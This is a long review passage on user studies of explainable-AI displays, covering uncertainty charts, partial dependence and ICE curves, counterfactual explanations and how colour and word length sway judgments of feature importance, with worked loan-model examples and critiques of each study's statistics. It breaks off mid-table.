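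Few readers could work out the 73% from two error bars. A hypothetical outcome plot makes the estimate easier by animating the chart. Each frame shows one possible set of values, drawn at random, so a viewer can see how often each bar is longer. Debt would have the longer bar in about 73 of every 100 frames.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), who proposed these animations, compared them with error bars and violin plots. People judged how reliably one quantity exceeded another much more accurately with the animations. For most questions about a single quantity, the three displays worked about equally well. Someone reading a feature ranking also has to judge whether an order is reliable, so the animations may help in explanation tools too.

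An animation is no use on paper, however. Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj (2025), in *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics*, propose a static alternative. Their software redraws the same chart for many random samples and averages the images, so that a bar with an uncertain length gets a blurred end. The number of redrawings determines how much the blur covers. If a new sample is equally likely to take any place in order among the $n$ earlier ones, it falls outside their range only when it is the lowest or the highest of all $n+1$. Therefore

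$$\Pr(\text{new value lies in the range})\ge 1-\frac{2}{n+1}=\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With 39 redrawings, each bar's blur, taken separately, covers at least 95% of that bar's possible values. But averaging the images hides which values occurred together in the same frame, so a viewer can no longer count how often the bar for debt exceeds the bar for income.

Charts can also mislead by showing an interval unsuited to what the reader is judging, even if the interval is correct and the reader understands it. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared confidence intervals for a mean with prediction intervals, which show where individual outcomes are likely to fall. People who saw confidence intervals underestimated how much individual outcomes varied, overestimated the treatment's effect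 and were willing to pay more for it. Rescaling the axis reduced these errors, but less than prediction intervals or animated plots did.

The same thing could happen with bankruptcy in the loan model, where a reader who sees an interval from 8.8 to 9.2 may conclude that bankruptcy moves every applicant's score by about 9 points. However, neither Hullman and colleagues nor Hofman and colleagues tested feature importance, and readers have more to interpret in an explanation than in a comparison of two quantities.

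### Showing uncertainty or suppressing it

Wang and colleagues tested attributions by asking people to act as quality inspectors at a winery, who estimate each wine's score from 0 to 100 and accept it if the score is above 50. A model predicted the score from five chemical properties, using data on 1,599 red wines. Two of the readings, alcohol and "vinegar taint", were uncertain. Everyone saw the readings and the predicted score, with the uncertainty of each, and the conditions differed in what else people saw.

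| Condition | Additional information |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Baseline | An attribution for each property |
| Show | The same attributions, each with a ± number for its uncertainty |
| Suppress | Attributions that give less weight to uncertain readings |
| ShowSuppress | The suppressed attributions, with their smaller ± numbers |

The researchers planned to use violin plots, but many people in an online pilot struggled to read them. They therefore replaced each plot with a single ± number, half the width of a 90% interval, so the results are evidence only about ± numbers. In other pilots, with people screened for their ability to read graphs, violin plots led to more trust than plain bars.

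Suppression changes the explanation itself. It adds a penalty to the formula that LIME minimises:

$$\underset{w}{\min}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-w^{\top}z\bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_d \sigma_d^2\,w_d^2 .$$

The first sum is LIME's usual one, with the explanation written as $w^{\top}z$. In the penalty, $w_d$ is the weight of feature $d$ in the explanation, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the error in its reading, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is larger for uncertain features, so the fitting procedure shifts some of their attribution to other features. For one wine, alcohol's attribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3, while sulphur dioxide's rose from +0.9 to +1.4.

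The argument for suppression is that a slightly different reading would then change the explanation less. In a simulation, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the readings and checked how closely the explanation's total still matched the model's original prediction. Suppression was more likely to improve the match when the ordinary explanation had been poor.

The argument against penalising uncertain readings in an explanation is that the model hasn't changed. It relies on alcohol as much as before, but the chart now gives alcohol about half the attribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may mislead people about which features affect the prediction, and they recommend showing the ordinary explanation as well. In the experiment, people could switch between the two by moving the mouse. Developers can also retrain the model with a similar penalty, so that the model itself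 relies less on uncertain readings.

### What twelve interviewees did with the numbers

Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them students, while they rated one or two wines using three of the explanations. Many said the ± numbers helped them understand the system. One had thought the uncertainty of the predicted score was a random estimate until she saw which readings it came from.

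Most interviewees were as confident in their decisions as before, and some became more confident. One who had decided to reject a wine became surer after learning how uncertain the attribution of alcohol was, because rejection seemed the safe choice. Others took the worst value in the interval and lowered their estimate, while one took the best value and raised it. Another became less certain about a wine's score because the attributions were uncertain too. He was counting the same uncertainty twice, because the score's uncertainty already included it.

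One interviewee used an uncertainty interval to defend what she already believed. She had learned from a background table that a low vinegar taint improves a wine, but the system gave it an attribution of −0.1. When she saw that this attribution was uncertain by 1.0, she concluded that the true value could be positive and raised her estimate of the score by one point. The interval also included equally large negative values, which she ignored.

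Her case suggests that an interval can let people keep a belief that the single number contradicted, so showing uncertainty may not reduce overconfidence. We can't tell from one interviewee how often this happens.

### What the larger experiment found

The main experiment took place online. Wang and colleagues analysed data from 131 of the 147 people who passed a screening quiz and finished. Each person used two of the five conditions and judged 15 wines with each. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from Baseline, and a dash means no significant difference. The ratings run from −3 to +3.

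| Measure | Baseline | Show | Suppress | ShowSuppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3* | – | – |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9* | 13.6 |
| Trust in the system | 1.35 | – | 1.92* | 1.87* |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | – | 1.74* | – |
| Helpfulness | 1.86 | – | 2.26* | 2.30* |

Showing the uncertainty made people about 20% slower and improved none of the other measures. The paper's introduction lists greater trust among the benefits of showing uncertainty, but the results don't support that. The experiment didn't test understanding, so the only evidence that the ± numbers helped people understand the model comes from the interviews.

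An exploratory analysis suggests that people differed in ways the averages don't show. When shown the ± numbers, people who tolerate uncertainty well gave scores that were on average 2.1 points from the system's, compared with 3.6 points for those who don't.

Suppression did better, but the evidence that it improved decisions is weaker than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues preregistered their main measures, which did not include the number of correct decisions. Neither Suppress nor ShowSuppress differed significantly from Baseline on the related measure that they did preregister, the distance between a person's score and the true score.

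The system also got all the wines right. Every predicted score was on the same side of 50 as the true score, so anyone who followed the system would have made 15 correct decisions. People who averaged 12.6 had mostly gone wrong by overruling it.

A display that persuades people to follow such a system will improve their results whether or not it helps them to judge it. Suppose people follow the system on 1.3 more wines out of 15, and do so just as readily when it is wrong. If $a$ is the share of its predictions that are right, they gain

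$$1.3a-1.3(1-a)=1.3(2a-1)$$

correct decisions. This is 1.3 when the system is always right, about 0.3 when it is right 60% of the time, and nothing when it is right half of the time. Nearly all the wines were borderline cases, on which a real model would often be wrong.

People in the Suppress condition trusted the system more, although the model was the same and no more accurate. Only the amount of uncertainty they saw had changed. If they had trusted the system too little before, their trust was now closer to the right level, but if it had been about right, it was now too high. Wang and colleagues expect that suppressed explanations would also lead people to trust wrong predictions, but they leave testing this to future work.

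### Trust and displayed certainty

To test whether people's trust is well calibrated, researchers have to vary how much trust a model deserves. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, did this with 196 people and models that recognise handwritten digits. Everyone saw accuracy figures. A group of 100 also saw a few examples and a visual explanation called Unsupervised DeepView, a map with one dot per image that marks which images are uncertain. The map shows uncertainty about predictions, or about how easily someone could fool the model with an altered image, but not which features matter.

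The visual group compared two models with identical accuracy figures. One model marked far fewer images as uncertain, and those were the badly written ones, as they should be. The other marked many more, and less sensibly. On a scale from 1 (most trust) to 6, people rated the more certain model 2.91 and the other 3.51.

People preferred the better model, and Newen and colleagues conclude from this that the method supports trust calibration. But the better model also displayed more certainty. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 had looked at how many images were uncertain, and 29 had checked whether the labels on the examples made sense. The 36 would have preferred an overconfident model for the same reason. Pairing the more certain map with the worse model would have shown whether people can tell a better model from one that only looks more certain.

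People did not find the maps more satisfying than accuracy figures alone, and they didn't trust them more. Newen and colleagues also report a significant difference in mistrust, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the 0.05 threshold they had set.

Other research also suggests that the display people trust most may not be the most useful one. *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports two experiments, with 695 and 389 people, on charts that combine many forecasts of deaths from a disease. People shown a small selection of representative forecasts made the most accurate judgements about the future and were least surprised by what happened. Charts that summarised all the forecasts seemed to produce more trust. In the first experiment, the researchers tested the selection chart seven weeks after the others, so that comparison was not fully randomised. These were not feature-importance charts either, but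 the results give designers a reason not to choose an uncertainty display by its trust ratings.

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) combined explanations with prediction uncertainty. They asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, first alone and then with help from a model. One group saw only the model's prediction. Another also saw the probability the model assigned to that prediction, and a third saw both of these and how reliable the model was for each kind of answer. The last group saw all of this plus local and global SHAP explanations.

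People shown only the probability did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Adding explanations didn't raise accuracy, but people who saw them rated their understanding of the model higher and did better on a test of it. Papantonis and Belle conclude that the two kinds of information complement each other. However, the explanation group had been introduced to the charts, and had to answer at least two of three questions about them correctly to take part. Some of the group's advantage may have come from this training, or from excluding people who found the charts hard to read.

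Across the groups, people rated their own understanding of the model 4.6% higher when it assigned a high probability to its prediction. Ratings were highest when people were also confident in their own answer. A confident prediction that matches a person's own view feels easy to understand, but it gives no further evidence about which features the model relied on.

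## Showing how the model behaves across varied inputs

Some displays are made by changing a model's inputs and recording what the model does. They can show a borrower what her score would be if she paid off some of her debt, or show a developer how the model treats people of different ages, which an attribution can't. They can also correct beliefs that a single explanation would leave unchanged, but some average over many cases and so hide what the individual cases would show.

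### The average curve

A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one feature changes. The software sets that feature to the same value in every case, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model and averages the results. It repeats this for a series of values and joins the averages into a curve. With small changes of notation, *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the formula as

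$$\mathrm{PD}_j(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(t,\,x_{-j}^{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $t$ is the value given to feature $j$, $x_{-j}^{(k)}$ stands for all the other features of case $k$, and $n$ is the number of cases. In the simple loan formula, the average prediction is 70 when everyone owes $12,000 and 62 when everyone owes $20,000, so the curve for debt is a straight line that falls by one point per $1,000.

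The average can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Suppose another lender's model starts from 70 points. For homeowners, it adds a point for each year of age above 45 and subtracts one for each year below. For renters, it does the reverse. Half the applicants own their homes, and the average age is 45.

| Age | Homeowner's score | Renter's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
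| 45 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 65 | 90 | 50 | 70 |

The partial dependence curve for age is flat. A reader would conclude that the model ignores age, although one more year would change every applicant's score.

A SHAP ranking would show that the model relies on age. A 65-year-old homeowner scores 20 points above the average, and SHAP attributes 10 points each to age and home ownership, because neither changes the expected score on its own. For a renter of the same age, the attribution to age is −10. The mean absolute attribution for age is therefore well above zero, but the ranking does not show that the signs differ.

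*VINE* (2019), a paper on displaying interactions between features, describes the partial dependence curve as the best guess at a prediction when only one feature is known. This is true only if the features are unrelated. If nine in ten 25-year-olds rent, the best guess for a 25-year-old is 86, but the curve still shows 70. Like the most widely used version of SHAP, the partial dependence calculation includes unlikely cases, such as 20-year-olds with 15 years in the same job. *VINE* lists the assumption of unrelated features among the method's weaknesses. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises against the plot when features are highly correlated, as they often are in medicine.

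### One curve for each case

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, one for each case, to show differences that the average hides. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves, as *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out. For the age model, the ICE plot would look like a large X, with lines rising for homeowners and falling for renters.

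Thousands of curves would be unreadable, so *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) plots only those at the lowest prediction, the highest, and each tenth of the way between. When these curves diverge from the average curve, the average is often hiding an interaction between features. A curve that runs parallel to the average, above or below it, doesn't suggest an interaction.

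The healthcare guide also suggests drawing a separate average curve for each group. Two lines would be enough for the age model, but the developer would first have to think of separating homeowners from renters. With ICE curves, she doesn't have to guess the right group, but the curves don't show which feature separates the rising lines from the falling ones.

People find interactions hard to read even when a chart shows them. All five machine-learning experts who tried FINCH, the tool that plots average predictions for similar cases, quickly understood its curves for single features. But Kleinau and colleagues report that all five struggled with its display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it. Lay readers have a more basic difficulty. All nine interviewees in the credit-card study took the shape of an ICE curve as a measure of importance.

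A developer can check how much an average curve leaves out by using a measure proposed in *How Much Can We See?* (2019), which compares the model's predictions with the values on the partial dependence curve. For age in the second lender's model, the comparison would show that the curve accounts for none of the differences between applicants. A developer with one plot per feature also has to combine the plots into a picture of the model, and the paper notes that there was no known research on how well people can do this with more than two partial dependence plots.

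### Single counterfactuals and intervals

A counterfactual starts from the outcome instead of the feature. Suppose our original applicant, with her score of 60, needs 65 to get the loan. A single counterfactual could tell her that she would have reached 65 if she had owed $15,000 instead of $20,000. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as a debt of $10,000 to $15,000 and an income of $30,000 to $35,000. Every combination within the ranges must reach the target:

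$$f(x)\ge \tau \quad\text{whenever}\quad \ell_i\le x_i\le u_i \ \text{ for every feature } i,$$

where $\tau$ is the target and $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of the range for feature $i$. The worst combination here, the lowest income with the highest debt, gives exactly 65.

An interval counterfactual covers a range of possible inputs, so it might teach people more about the model than a single counterfactual does. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this with 236 people recruited online and randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw SHAP importance scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The model estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features. Each counterfactual showed what would have to change for the estimate to be €50,000 lower.

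| Stage | What participants saw | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 houses | The features, the AI's estimate and the explanation | Estimate the true price | Only the interval group did better than the control group |
| 20 houses | The features, with the AI's estimate and the explanation shown after each answer | Estimate the true price and the AI's estimate | No significant differences |
| 30 houses | The features, three of them hidden for half of the houses | Choose whether to rely on the AI or on oneself | The interval group chose the AI more often than the control group, but only when all features were visible |

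The abstract says that the results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other explanations, which is stronger than the results allow. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation. On their standardised scale, intervals reduced the error in the first stage by 0.164 compared with no explanation, single counterfactuals by 0.123 and importance scores by 0.097. Only the first of these was statistically significant, but the second was three quarters as large and had a p-value of 0.079. That intervals beat the control group while single counterfactuals narrowly failed to do so is not evidence that intervals are better than single counterfactuals. (The abstract also calls the design within-subjects, although each person saw only one type of explanation.)

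The researchers treat the smaller price errors as a sign that participants understood the model better. But participants could see the AI's estimate during that stage, and the AI was generally more accurate than they were, so they could do better just by following it more closely, as in the wine experiment. The second stage tested understanding more directly by asking participants to predict the AI's estimate from the features alone, and no explanation gave an advantage there.

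### Letting people try other values

Interactive tools let users test changes of their own, whereas static charts show only the changes a designer chose in advance. *The What-If Tool* (2019) presents software that plots how the prediction for a chosen case changes as one feature varies. The software can also average these results over the whole dataset, so that a developer can check whether a local pattern holds generally. Both charts are labelled partial dependence plots, though the first is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. A user who overlooks the difference could assume that the curve for one case describes the whole dataset.

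*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested whether exploration helps people who know little about machine learning. Eighty participants in a Paris laboratory advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. Everyone saw a card for each feature with its SHAP attribution. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version that added context, exploration, both or neither.

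The context consisted of an introduction to the model, a note by an insurance expert on why each feature matters, and a card explaining that the model didn't use gender. Exploration let people re-sort the cards and open a page showing Marianne's price with other values of a feature. For example, her price was €187.22 with her own car and ranged from €143.91 to €236.81 with other cars.

Participants answered 22 questions about which features affected the price, whether they raised or lowered it, and whether their effects would differ for another person. They could also answer "I don't know".

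| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Bove (2023) gives the full analysis in a thesis, *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*. Adding context and adding exploration both significantly increased satisfaction. Context raised the average score by 1.15 answers, just short of significance (p = 0.06), and exploration did not improve understanding.

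The exploration page may have shown the wrong kind of variation for this test. It changed Marianne's features one at a time but never showed another customer. In the second lender's model, a homeowner who tried different ages would see her score rise steadily with age, with no sign that renters' scores fall with age. The test also had no questions about what the price would be if a feature changed, which the page could have taught.

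Bove reports that an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019) had the opposite result, with people who could interact with the model understanding it better but being no more satisfied. Bove suggests that people expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation pleases them. That might explain the satisfaction ratings, but not why exploration didn't improve understanding.

People can also explore a model's behaviour by asking questions. He and Aishwarya (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared a chat interface for explanations with a dashboard. The chat led to better understanding and more trust, but people relied too much on the AI with both interfaces, and more so when a large language model ran the conversation. The researchers suggest that an illusion of explanatory depth caused this overreliance. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*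 (2026) also warns that a fluent assistant could strengthen the illusion.

### One counterfactual or twenty-three

In a second experiment, Bove varied the number of examples. The analysis covered 109 people who knew little about AI or finance. They read about Swann, a freelance designer whose loan application a model had rejected. One group saw a single counterfactual, another saw 23, and a third saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, including a rating of how feasible each change was.

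| Version | Correct answers out of 7 |
|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 4.16 |
| 23 counterfactuals | 5.14 |
| 23 with comparison tools | 5.00 |

Both groups with 23 examples did significantly better than the group with one. They seem to have understood better what a counterfactual is. Having more answers on the screen doesn't alone explain the difference, because all seven questions concerned a counterfactual that everyone had seen. The comparison tools didn't improve understanding further.

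Participants also explained in their own words why the model had rejected the loan. Of the 35 people in the group with one example, 21 added reasons from their own beliefs, such as the lack of a savings account. In the other two groups, 15 and 11 did so. More examples may have reduced guesswork, but people who have 23 suggestions to write about also have less need to invent their own.

The additional examples led to a new mistake. Each counterfactual was enough on its own to change the decision, but 15 people in the two groups with many examples thought they could combine changes from different ones. One recommended borrowing less, finding a new job and waiting ten years, taking each change from a separate example. This would be more than Swann needed to do if the model just adds up its features, but the changes might cancel each other out if the features interact. In each group, 12 or 13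 people clearly understood from the examples that the smallest suggested change would have been enough.

### Local, global and combined explanations

A designer can also put an explanation of one case next to a summary of the whole model. In 2021, Radensky, Downey and colleagues tested this combination in a system that recommended computer-science papers (*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*). The local explanation listed two to four terms that had led the system to recommend a paper, and the global explanation listed the 80 terms with the most influence on the whole feed.

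In a first study, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their choice. Fifteen used the local and global explanations in separate sessions, and the other 15 used both together. Those who used both together agreed more strongly that they could explain how the system should change to give better recommendations. The p-values were 0.030 against local explanations alone and 0.015 against global ones alone, but neither difference remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Nine of the 30 said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, which may have been partly due to the layout.

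The second study, with another 30 researchers, tested whether people could spot mistakes. Each participant judged whether six recommended papers were relevant to a set topic and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. The score was

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{6}s_i c_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $s_i$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Participants also had to pick out a relevant paper that the system would wrongly rank last. Radensky and colleagues found no significant differences between the three conditions on either task, and the self-rated advantage of combined explanations didn't recur.

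This score mixes correctness with certainty. A participant who gives five right answers at a confidence of 2 and one wrong answer at a confidence of 4 scores 6, and so does one who gives four right and two wrong answers, all at a confidence of 3. So even a significant difference in scores would not have shown whether combined explanations made people more accurate or only changed how sure they were.

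On one of the two topics, misinformation on social media, people with both local and global explanations took longer to judge the six papers, though this comparison was unplanned and included only 22 people. The feed for this topic had become too focused on the coronavirus. People could see this from the global explanation, which listed related terms near the top, but someone with only local explanations would have had to compare several papers to notice.

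### Whether more cases correct a belief

If a developer believes that age raises everyone's score, one falling line for a renter is enough to prove her wrong, while a hundred rising lines for homeowners would only make her more certain. Which cases she sees therefore matters more than how many. If she draws $n$ cases at random and a fraction $p$ of all cases contradict her belief, the chance that she sees none of them is

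$$(1-p)^n .$$

If half of applicants rent, ten random cases will all be homeowners about once in a thousand tries. If a tenth of applicants are exceptions, like the bankrupt ones in the earlier loan example, ten random cases will include none of them 35% of the time, and 32 cases will include none about 3% of the time.

The formula doesn't apply when people choose the cases themselves. Someone who tries only inputs that fit her theory can keep confirming it indefinitely. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* cites evidence that people process explanations with a confirmation bias, which allows misconceptions to persist. A tool could counter this by choosing contrasting examples, or by showing the case that deviates most from the average curve.

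Even well-chosen cases don't help people who fail to see what the cases have in common. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) showed people with machine-learning experience 32 example images for each of two tasks. Some also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model. Each of the seven groups seems to have had only about six people, judging by the reported percentages and margins of error.

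In one task, people decided which of two models was more likely to be right about whether an image contained a train or bus. One model had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks instead. People without maps chose correctly 68% of the time. Others saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers had designed to point to the right answer, and their score of 76% was not a significant improvement. But 42% of people with oracle maps mentioned the problem with cars when they described the models, compared with 17% of those without maps.

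The other task was to predict whether blurring part of an image would change the model's output. When the model had found no train or bus in the original, blurring didn't change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83% mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with ordinary saliency maps. Some of the others proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour. The groups were small, so the percentages are very uncertain, but they suggest that a detailed explanation of each case can distract people from a pattern across cases.

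None of these experiments measured how sure people were that a feature was important to the model.

| Experiment | Main test of understanding | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | Predicting the AI's estimate | No ratings of certainty reported |
| Car insurance | Statements about features and their effects | Satisfaction |
| Rejected loan | Statements about counterfactuals | Satisfaction |
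| Paper recommender, first study | None | Whether the explanations helped them |
| Paper recommender, second study | Spotting the system's mistakes | Confidence that papers were relevant, and ability to explain improvements |
| Trains and buses | Choosing a model and predicting the effect of blurring | No ratings of certainty reported |

The car-insurance experiment came closest to testing beliefs about features, but its satisfaction ratings don't measure certainty, because a person can like an interface and still doubt what it shows. The 2024 study of disease-risk explanations measured people's confidence in statements about feature importance but didn't vary the number of cases.

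Researchers could run a direct test with the second lender's model. They would show participants a few homeowners, ask how sure they were that age raises the score for everyone, and then show half the participants more homeowners and the other half a mix of homeowners and renters. If certainty rose in both groups, people would be responding to the number of cases rather than to what the cases showed.

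## Which parts of an explanation people notice

A display that includes renters can correct a false belief about how age affects scores only if the reader notices the renters. If a lender's chart shows our applicant's debt as a pale grey bar and her income as a bright red one, a reader in a hurry may think that income mattered most, even though the attributions are still −8 for debt and −5 for income.

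Okeson and colleagues suspected that their developers had overlooked the spread in a beeswarm plot because it wasn't salient enough, but didn't vary salience by itself. Other experiments have kept the attributions fixed and changed how the display looked. They provide good evidence that colour, length and surrounding items affect how important a feature seems, but much less evidence that making a feature more noticeable helps people understand the model better.

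### Attention and judgement

Researchers can measure salience by asking people about it. *Write, Rank, or Rate* (2025), which compares ways of studying what charts convey, describes an experiment in which people saw a chart with one possible conclusion and rated how visually salient that conclusion was. Researchers can also track eye movements. *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025) reports that products that look different from the rest of a list attract more attention wherever they appear, and so do the products next to them. Shoppers' goals could override these visual cues. A red bar in an explanation may therefore also draw attention to the bars beside it, although a developer with a specific question might ignore it.

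The visual style of an explanation can also change what people conclude from it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, drew saliency maps of images as masks showing only the areas above a cut-off, as contour lines, or as heatmaps with a continuous range of colours. Participants judged whether each map matched an object in the picture, and the style significantly affected their answers. They also accepted maps that covered too much of the picture more readily than maps that covered too little of the object.

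The three styles differ in how much information they show as well as in what they emphasise, because a mask hides all differences between values on the same side of the cut-off. Experiments with coloured words come closer to separating the effect of how noticeable an attribution is from the effect of how much information the reader has.

### Rating the importance of a word

Explanations of text models often colour each word according to its attribution. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether anything besides the colour affects people's judgements. Fifty people recruited online each read 150 short sentences from reviews and were told that a model had classified each sentence as positive or negative. A deeper red meant a word had more influence. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to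 the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which produced 7,500 ratings.

The researchers assigned the colours at random, so a word's colour did not depend on its length. In a real explanation, "disappointing" might be both long and dark red, and it would be hard to tell whether its length or its colour had raised its rating.

There is no correct rating for a given shade, because nobody can say whether a medium red deserves a 4 or a 5. But if people judged by colour alone, words of the same shade would receive the same rating on average. Schuff and colleagues looked for departures from this pattern with a generalised additive mixed model. In simplified form, it is

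$$\ell=\sum_j f_j(x_j)+u_p+v_s, \qquad \text{rating}=r \ \text{ if }\ \theta_{r-1}<\ell+\varepsilon\le\theta_r .$$

$\ell$ is the word's perceived importance on a continuous scale. Each $x_j$ is a factor, such as colour intensity or word length, and $f_j$ is a curve fitted to the ratings that shows its effect. The curve would be flat for a factor that made no difference. The terms $u_p$ and $v_s$ allow for a person $p$ who rates everything highly and a sentence $s$ that attracts high ratings. The term $\varepsilon$ is random variation, and the thresholds $\theta$ divide the scale into seven ratings. The full model also allows factors to interact.

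Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but word length also affected them. Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because longer words had larger coloured boxes, which made them seem more important. This doesn't explain the fall, which they leave partly to future work.

They repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of words in a fact-checking task. In a third study, they collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people, using attributions that Integrated Gradients had produced for a real English sentiment model. Word length had a significant effect in all three studies, while the other effects were less consistent.

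| Factor | Effect on ratings, with colour held fixed | Studies with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Longer words seem more important, up to a point | 3 of 3 |
| Sentence length | Words in longer sentences seem less important | 2 of 3 |
| Rank within the sentence | A word seems less important when others are darker | 2 of 3 |
| Order of the sentences | Ratings rise during the session | 2 of 3 |
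| Emotional strength | Strongly positive or negative words seem more important | 1 of 2 |
| Position in the sentence | The word's place affects its rating | 1 of 3 |

Some of these effects may have occurred because the question was unclear. One participant counted four shades in a sentence and rated a word in the third darkest shade 3. That rating is sensible if "important" means important compared with the other words, but under that reading the same attribution can seem smaller in one sentence than in another.

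Other effects came from people's beliefs rather than from what they noticed. Another participant rated a full stop 3, even though it was red, because they couldn't see why it would matter. A brighter red might not have changed the rating, because this person had noticed the colour and discounted it.

### Bar charts and adjusted colours

In the third study, each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with adjusted colours and 50 with a bar chart. The bars were in a separate area from the text, with a fixed top and bottom, so a long word took up no more of the chart than a short one with the same attribution.

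Schuff and colleagues used their statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. Software then lightened the colour of the overrated words and darkened that of the underrated ones, in many small steps. For example, a short word in a long sentence would become a deeper red.

The bar chart almost completely removed the effect of word length, while the adjusted colours replaced it with a different one that the researchers consider equally distorting. Ratings stayed steady during the session with adjusted colours, which the researchers count as a success. But ratings had not risen significantly with ordinary colours in this study, so there may have been little to correct.

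Most of the other distortions remained with both displays. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed limits to stop people from judging words relative to one another, but found no such improvement.

Adjusting colours can also give two words with the same attribution different colours, so someone who reads the shades accurately will reach the wrong conclusion. The suppressed attributions in the wine experiment have the same drawback. Bars avoid this problem because their lengths still represent the original attributions.

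People may not like the display that distorts their judgement least. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each classify 200 articles with a model's help. The display showed each word's weight by background colour, text brightness or a bar below the word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated coloured backgrounds 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness and bars 1.75. They also found the bars more frustrating. However, Carvallo and colleagues didn't test how accurately the experts read the weights, and five people are too few to show what doctors generally prefer.

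### The influence of neighbouring words

A word's rating can also depend on the colours of the words beside it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 100 people and 150 Wikipedia sentences. Participants rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7, as in the earlier studies, and were told the model was separating facts from non-facts. Sixty-four saw random colours, and 36 saw colours based on a real model's SHAP attributions.

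When words were coloured at random, people rated a moderately coloured word as more important if the word to its left was darker and belonged to the same phrase. In "New York", for example, a dark "New" would raise the rating of a moderately coloured "York". The researchers call this assimilation. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important, which they call contrast.

With SHAP attributions, both effects came from the neighbour to the right within the phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suspect the difference arose because SHAP attributions within a sentence depend on one another. The experiments therefore support more strongly the general claim that neighbouring words matter than any rule about which neighbour matters or in which direction. The effects were also weak compared with that of the word's own colour. But both experiments reproduced the effect of word length.

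Assimilation isn't necessarily a mistake. If "New" and "York" influence a model only as a pair, SHAP divides the credit between them, much as it divided the penalty for having both a low income and a high debt, so a reader who treats the phrase as one unit may understand the model better than one who reads each colour separately. Contrast is harder to defend, since a dark colour on an unrelated word is no reason to think "York" mattered less. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should show importance word by word at all.

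### Adding information to a bar chart

SHAP's software offers two charts that show how our loan applicant's attributions connect the average prediction of 70 with her own prediction of 60, which a bar chart can leave out. A waterfall plot starts at 70 and begins each bar where the previous one ended, reaching 65 after income, 57 after debt and finally 60. A force plot puts all the bars on one line, with those that raise the prediction on one side of the final value and those that lower it on the other.

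The additional information makes the bars harder to compare. In an ordinary bar chart, every bar starts from zero, so the reader can easily see that debt has the longest one. In a waterfall plot, the bars start at different points, and the reader has to follow the steps between them. Following the steps may be worthwhile for someone checking how a prediction adds up, but it could distract someone who only wants to know which feature mattered most.

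*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people benefit from the more elaborate charts. The first experiment included 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree. A model estimated the prices of two Boston houses from 12 features. Each person saw a different type of chart for each house. For each chart, they answered two questions about which features were important, four about the direction of features' effects and three about how attributions combine.

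The experiment's regression results imply roughly these chances that a typical participant would answer correctly, averaged over the two houses:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
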